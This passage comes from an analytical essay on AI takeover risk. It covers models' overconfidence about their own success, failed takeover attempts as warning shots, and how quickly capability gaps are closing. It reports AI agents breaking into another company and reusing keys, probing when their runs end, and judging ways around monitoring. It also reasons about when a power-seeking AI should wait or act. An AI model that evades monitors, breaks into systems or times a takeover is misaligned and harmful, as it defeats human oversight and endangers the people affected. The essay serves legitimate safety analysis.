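| Average prediction after reviewing the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Telling success from failure, before starting | 62% | 53% | 64% |
| Telling success from failure, after reviewing the work | 58% | 51% | 55% |

All three models predicted success rates at least double their actual rates. Before any work began, Gemini's predicted chance of success averaged 99%. The models were no better at telling good results from bad ones after seeing the finished work, and may have been slightly worse, though with 100 tasks the difference could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking answer raised the reviewing models' confidence and distracted them from how hard the task was.

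Claude also became less confident as it worked through a task. Its average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. Its confidence fell about as much on tasks it went on to solve as on tasks it failed, so an AI like this might abandon a good plan halfway through as readily as a bad one.

Telling the reviewers to look for bugs made them less overconfident. The share of failed attempts that they gave at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. The instruction lowered all of GPT's estimates by about the same amount. It seemed to lower Claude's and Gemini's estimates more for failed work than for successful work, which would mean they had become better at recognizing their own failures, but the evidence for this was weak.

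An agent planning a takeover might try to correct its judgment by asking other models, but that would have helped little in this experiment. Before starting the tasks, all three models made the same prediction about success or failure on 87% of them, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

There is less evidence on whether the newest models can predict their own success. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested some of them on a related kind of self-knowledge, how well they judge and control the time they spend on a task. An agent that has to finish before the next security check needs to know whether it has time. When told to work for a set period with a clock available, GPT-6 Astra typically missed by a factor of 1.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 by a factor of 2.9. Agents mostly overestimated how long a task would take them, whereas people tend to underestimate. An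 agent that made the same error about a takeover plan might pass up an opportunity that gave it enough time.

Agents may also try to find out how much time they have left. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite an investigation into agents, probably from OpenAI's internal runs, that used an outside signal to test when their runs would end. An agent that learned its run would end tonight would have much less reason to wait than one that expected to continue for a month.

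These experiments suggest that the third of Kokotajlo's skills has not come first. The models are also worse at this skill where it matters most for a takeover. METR found that Anthropic's best models were near chance at telling effective ways around monitoring from ineffective ones, so they would probably be poor at judging whether a secret plan would work. If AIs with this profile wanted power, they would probably make some attempts that a better judge would put off.

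Models' optimism about programming tasks may not extend to takeover, however, because it may come partly from being trained to attempt the programming tasks that people give them. A model might be much more doubtful about overthrowing a government. It could also become more cautious by reading about other agents' failures, much as Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious after failing contracts. Developers also have a commercial reason to improve models' self-knowledge, because a coding agent is far more useful if it can tell when its work is wrong. Better self-knowledge would also bring AIs closer to Kokotajlo's quiet mutineers.

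For the same reason, the lack of any known takeover attempt isn't very reassuring. It is good evidence against there being AIs that want power and are bad at judging their chances, because some of them would probably have tried and been noticed. It is much weaker evidence against there being AIs that want power and know they should wait, since we would see no attempts even if they existed. AIs that know to wait seem unlikely at present because the models' judgment is poor, but that argument will weaken as their judgment improves.

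### What a failed attempt would be worth as a warning

A failure helps people only if they notice it, understand it and respond. The researchers in the 2020 exchange disagreed about what would count as a warning. Kokotajlo at first meant events that killed someone or lost millions of dollars, because a warning had to persuade people whom weaker evidence hadn't. Shah counted anything that could create agreement among experts, even if developers caught it during training. One of Shah's examples was an AI that learned to score points in a boat-racing game by going round in circles instead of finishing the race. Kokotajlo thought such examples were already good evidence of danger but hadn't persuaded most people. By the end of the exchange, Kokotajlo had moved towards Shah's definition.

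How much the response matters is easy to show with a simple model. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failure has a chance $r$ of leading people to prevent all further attempts. If attempts continue until one of these things happens, the chance that an AI eventually takes over is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)r}.$$

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that one succeeds before a failure leads to an effective response is about 10% when half of all failures lead to one, 34% when one in ten does, and 72% when one in 50 does. These figures assume that AIs don't get better between attempts. If they do, a slow response is even more dangerous.

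A 2026 forum post on preparing for warning shots argues that people can do a lot to raise $r$. Its reasons to expect warnings include uneven abilities and the frequent replacement of models, which might push an AI into a desperate early attempt. Governments usually respond better to a visible failure than to a forecast, so an incident could make strict rules politically possible. But the response could easily be bad, so the post recommends planning responses to different kinds of incident in advance. In July, a commenter thought the Hugging Face break-in looked like the kind of event the post had described.

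Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more doubtful that a failed attempt would come first in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think an AI capable of defeating humanity wouldn't make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any warning would have to come from a much weaker AI, and people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies might argue that they needed to build better AI quickly to defend against the next one. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect each incident to be only a little worse than the one before, so that people get used to them.

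Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of a wasted warning is COVID-19. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance that it did should have been enough to stop research that makes viruses more dangerous, but in August 2025 such research was continuing largely without restriction. The comparison isn't exact, because an AI attack may be easier to trace than a virus. OpenAI linked the July attack to its own agents within about ten days of its start, but a more capable AI might take care to leave less evidence.

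Yudkowsky and Soares also give examples of people learning well from disasters. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers worked out the probable causes and changed the spacecraft, which they could do because they understood every part of it. AI companies, in contrast, often retrain a model until the bad behavior becomes rare, without finding out exactly what caused it. This is a serious problem, but companies can find some of the causes. OpenAI found training rewards that help explain its agents' behavior in July, and it can change those rewards.

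OpenAI's record that summer gives some support to both sides. In June, the company had full access to the evidence and still missed a fairly clear warning. It responded much more strongly to the larger failure in July, but only after the agents had broken into another company.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with the forum post that warnings will be much more useful if people prepare now. They point out that a shock tends to benefit whoever already has a plan. For example, American officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq used the September 11 attacks as their opportunity. They differ from the post in wanting governments to halt the development of more advanced AI without waiting for another incident.

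A failed takeover attempt could also be a disaster. An AI might release a dangerous virus or shut down a power grid as part of its plan, harming people even if it never gained control. An AI that expected to be replaced and made an attempt with a 5% chance of success would have little reason to limit the damage. A failed attempt might also make the next one easier if it left something useful behind, like the keys that some of OpenAI's agents reused in July.

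The warnings most likely to persuade people may therefore be the ones that do the most harm. Hubinger made a similar point about nuclear power, that studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory is not the same as having Chernobyl as an example. Shah's kind of warning, which developers catch in training and experts find convincing, would do far less harm, but it would help only if the people who decide how to build and use AI listened to those experts.

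## How fast the weak areas are improving

An AI that wanted power and knew its own weaknesses might wait for them to disappear, so it matters how long they will last. Some researchers expect AI abilities to stay very uneven for years. Others think the remaining weaknesses could disappear quickly, perhaps because AI will do the research that removes them. The results from 2026 support the first view for some abilities and the second for others.

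### Why the unevenness might last

Toner, who works at a policy research center at Georgetown University, gives four reasons to expect the unevenness in AI abilities to continue. Some tasks are much harder to check than others, some depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, some involve opponents who want the AI to fail, and some are physical.

Checking matters because of how developers now train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes whatever led to the high scores more likely. This works very well for mathematics and programming, where a computer can mark the answers, but much less well for business strategy, where the results may take years to arrive. Another of Toner's examples, planning a child's summer from a list of overlapping camps, isn't intellectually demanding but is hard to score.

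A rough calculation shows how much slow feedback hinders training. Suppose one way of doing a task succeeds 50% of the time and another 55%. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence takes about 1,600 tries of each. If each try is a programming exercise that takes a minute to run and mark, one computer needs a little over two days, and a thousand computers need about three minutes. If each try is a new business that takes three months to succeed or fail, the developer needs 3,200 businesses. Simulated businesses would be cheaper, but the model would learn what works in the simulation, which may not work in a real market.

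*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubts that developers can solve this with AI judges, human preferences or simulated research. That may be too pessimistic, since human preferences worked well enough to turn language models into usable chatbots. But rating a five-year plan takes longer than the minute a person needs to rate a chatbot's answer.

The record so far fits Toner's account. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures of AI ability began rising faster around the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check, and would like more benchmarks from outside programming and mathematics.

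An attempt to take power would run into all four of Toner's difficulties, though unwritten knowledge might be the least serious for agents inside an AI company. Toner's example is a colleague who manages university grants and has to know which official documents are out of date and whom to call for an exception. Agents at an AI company would find much more of what they needed written down in code, documents and staff messages.

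Toner accepts that AI may eventually do most or all things better than people, but argues that if some abilities arrive years before others, a lot can happen in between.

### How a weakness could disappear suddenly

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, co-wrote the study of consultants that popularized the word "jagged" for AI's uneven abilities. In *The Shape of AI* (2025), he argues that a single bottleneck can hold back an otherwise very capable system. When developers fix it, the system can improve very suddenly, because its other abilities were already there.

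Suppose a plan has five steps that must all work, and four of them work 90% of the time while the fifth works 5% of the time. The plan succeeds about 3% of the time. Improving only the weak step to 90% raises that to 59%. An earlier improvement in the four strong steps from 80% to 90% would have raised the plan's success rate only from 2% to 3%, so someone who watched only finished plans would have seen almost no progress before the jump.

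The chance of overall success jumps only when the last bottleneck is fixed, though. If two of the five steps each work 5% of the time, fixing one still leaves a 3% chance. Current models have several weak areas, and their physical skills are unlikely to catch up at the same time as their judgment.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects progress in the weak areas to be gradual. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), he and Cotra discussed whether the outside world limits how fast AI can improve. He thought AI would have to learn to handle unusual cases by encountering them in real organisations. That takes time, and people don't like being test subjects for a system that still makes mistakes.

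Cotra asked whether training on games, code and simulations might carry over to messier tasks. Of these, Cotra was most worried about surviving without human support, making money and avoiding shutdown, which are close to the middle stages of a takeover attempt. Narayanan agreed that strong carry-over from games to open-ended tasks would be strong evidence against the speed limit.

Narayanan and Cotra also disagreed about reliability. Narayanan pointed out that agents do better where errors do little harm. A research tool that writes a bad paragraph wastes a minute of the reader's time, while a shopping agent that orders the wrong thing wastes money. Cotra proposed that a small team build a slow, expensive agent that checked everything three times, to see whether it would be reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding. Narayanan said that success would be "super convincing", but he had seen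 no sign that extra computing power alone could make the agents of the time reliable.

The UK's AISI took a position between the two. Its *Understanding AI Trajectories*, by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, listed unreliability, poor adaptability and a lack of original insight among the main limitations as of September 2025. Much of the progress on these had come from more computing power, but Heitmann and colleagues were unsure how much of the remaining progress would require new research ideas.

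Narayanan doubted that progress would be rapid, but wasn't confident that weaknesses would keep people safe. Narayanan thought we should assume that every model can escape and copy itself, and build defences that don't rely on this being difficult. If weak models spread first, people can strengthen those defences gradually. This seems sensible whichever of them is right about the speed of progress.

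### Faster AI research

People who expect the unevenness to end often argue that AI will automate AI research and then fix its own weaknesses. Toner thinks they might be right. The best evidence that this process has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August to October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The estimate is very uncertain, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR wouldn't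 be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The figure for all developers is lower, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

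According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Readers can't check most of the argument for this because Anthropic, to avoid helping its competitors, redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

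METR found nothing that would obviously stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks too. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

Doubling the overall pace would require AI to speed up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments.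 If these matter equally and the growth in computing power hasn't changed, then

$$\text{speed-up of algorithms} = \sqrt{\text{speed-up of researchers' work}}.$$

Researchers would therefore have to work four to nine times as fast. Easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra raises this to about ten times, though with great uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

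A tenfold speed-up would also require that researchers do no more than a tenth of their old work at the old speed. Either AI would already be helping with judgment, or the judgment it couldn't help with would take up at most a tenth of the work. The second case would resemble the 2025 espionage campaign, in which people spent a few minutes directing hours of work by Claude. Research could then speed up tenfold while the models' judgment stayed poor. Agents attempting a takeover would have to supply the judgment that researchers had supplied, or get it from a person.

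AI progress has repeatedly been faster than professional forecasters expected. Cotra's January 2026 forecast for software was meant to hold until the end of the year, but by March Cotra thought it was too conservative. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, and METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration.

These misses are a good reason to distrust cautious forecasts about software. They are weaker evidence about stealth or strategy, because the forecasts concerned abilities that were already strong. METR's measure of acceleration also relies mostly on tasks with clear answers. Suppose a weakness would have taken two years to fix at the old pace. If the acceleration applies to it, fixing it would take about 18 months at 1.3 times the old pace, one year at twice the pace and eight months at three times. If the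 acceleration doesn't apply, the weakness would still last two years. At twice the old pace, the strong abilities would make about four years' worth of progress in that time, and the profile would become more uneven.

AI companies expect to automate the harder parts of research fairly soon. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The writer Benjamin Todd, extending Anthropic's internal figures, projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027. Both dates depend on the models learning to do work that people still do partly because they have better judgment.

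### Adapting to unfamiliar settings

The fastest improvement in a weak area has been on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small game-like environments. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

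GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% when testers connected it to the games with the standard setup, and 100% when they used one adapted for OpenAI's models. Some apparent gaps in ability may therefore be due to missing tools, which agents that write software well can sometimes build themselves, as the Astra models did on AISI's simulated network.

Scores might have risen because the models became more adaptable in general, or because developers trained them on similar games after seeing the benchmark. The result would be less impressive in the second case, but it would still show that a gap this wide can close in eight months when developers have a score to train on.

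The carry-over that Cotra and Narayanan discussed evidently isn't guaranteed between working out unfamiliar games and working out an unfamiliar market. In the same month that Fable 5.2 scored 79%, it came only 12th on the simulated vending machine business, and GPT-6.2 Astra then failed to make a single sale in Andon Labs' test with real businesses. One likely reason is that a game responds to every move, whereas a customer who was turned away usually doesn't come back.

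Models are therefore getting better within months at adapting to settings that respond quickly. Robots have also become better at doing practised chores in homes they haven't seen. But businesses and institutions respond slowly, and no benchmark like ARC-AGI-3 tests how well models adapt to them. Luna's first five months running a San Francisco shop are useful evidence, but they are only one run by one model.

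### Noticing and correcting mistakes

Something close to Cotra's slow, expensive agent now exists for hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra worked for hours on AISI's hardest network, repaired its own tools and succeeded every time. This doesn't show that computing power alone was enough, because the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network and developers had changed their training as well as their computing budgets. The test also differed from the one Narayanan found convincing, because nobody was defending the network and errors had almost no consequences for the agent.

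Progress looks slower in real work. Naam compares benchmark forecasts with company data for the same model. The forecast length of tasks the model can complete with 80% success is 33 times what OpenAI measured internally and 41 times what Google measured. OpenAI's figure rose between June and October, but much more slowly than forecast.

This doesn't cleanly measure self-correction either, because an agent can fail at real work when it misunderstands the request, lacks a password or is given an impossible task. Overall success rates can also rise without any improvement in recovery from mistakes, as Gus Hamilton's analysis of METR's older data suggested.

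Planting errors in a model's work and seeing whether it finds them would measure self-correction more directly. Sinha, Arun and colleagues did something similar in 2025, but with models that are now badly out of date. Repeating the test with several generations of models, on tasks where the error causes no immediate crash, would show how fast this weakness is disappearing. Agents have become much better at recovering from failures they can see, but there isn't yet a reliable measure of how well they find errors that cause no visible failure.

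### Judgment without quick feedback

In the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, models designed no evaluations that METR's staff found useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America quotes Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often writes with Narayanan, saying he isn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

However, a count of useful designs misses early progress. It stays at zero while bad designs become mediocre, and it might then rise quickly.

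*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured judgment with a simpler task. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could then change their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which the researchers strongly preferred one proposal, and asked models to pick the better one in each pair.

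Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers about which of two proposals was better 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree about 77% of the time. A coin flip would agree 50% of the time, so Fable was a little over a third of the way from guessing to human performance. This result is uncertain, because someone guessing on 92 pairs would do as well as Fable about 4% of the time. The researchers could also be wrong about which proposals are better, since nobody carried out the research.

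*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a different benchmark with a similar name, produced a very different result. It tested models and 24 recruited experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each participant designed experiments and drew conclusions, but the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so better programming gave no advantage. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task.

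Models' efficiency on TasteVal has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If Opus 5.5 is on that trend, models overtook the best human attempts in roughly June 2026, about 3.6 months before Opus 5.5. Eight tasks are too few to show that models now choose experiments better than experts in general, but the result is more impressive because it compares models with the best human attempt instead of the average one.

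TASTE used an older model, but the kind of feedback may explain more of the difference. On TasteVal, a model could run an experiment and use the result to choose the next one, whereas on TASTE it had to judge which of two ideas was better without trying either. Across research as a whole, models may likewise be getting better quickly at deciding what to try next but lagging at deciding which problem is worth a year of work.

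A takeover attempt would need both kinds of decision. Agents exploring a network could work as Opus 5.5 did on TasteVal. Deciding whether to trust an employee with a secret would be much more like TASTE, because asking the employee is an experiment the agents might get to run only once.

Models' judgment about secrecy also has to be good relative to the people and systems watching them. A model that got twice as good at hiding might gain nothing if its monitors improved as much. Similarly, Narayanan said it's unclear what it would mean for AI to be good at running a company, because success depends on having an edge over competitors, who can use the same AI. Cotra agreed that the standard would keep rising but thought people might then have to leave the important decisions to AI. People might likewise come to depend entirely on the systems that monitor models.

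The most direct measure of this kind of judgment is still the early-2026 test on ways around Anthropic's monitoring, in which the company's models scored near chance. Developers would learn far more about stealth by repeating it regularly with new models than by running another programming benchmark. They would need to keep the questions out of training, though, because the test could also be used to train a model's judgment about secrecy.
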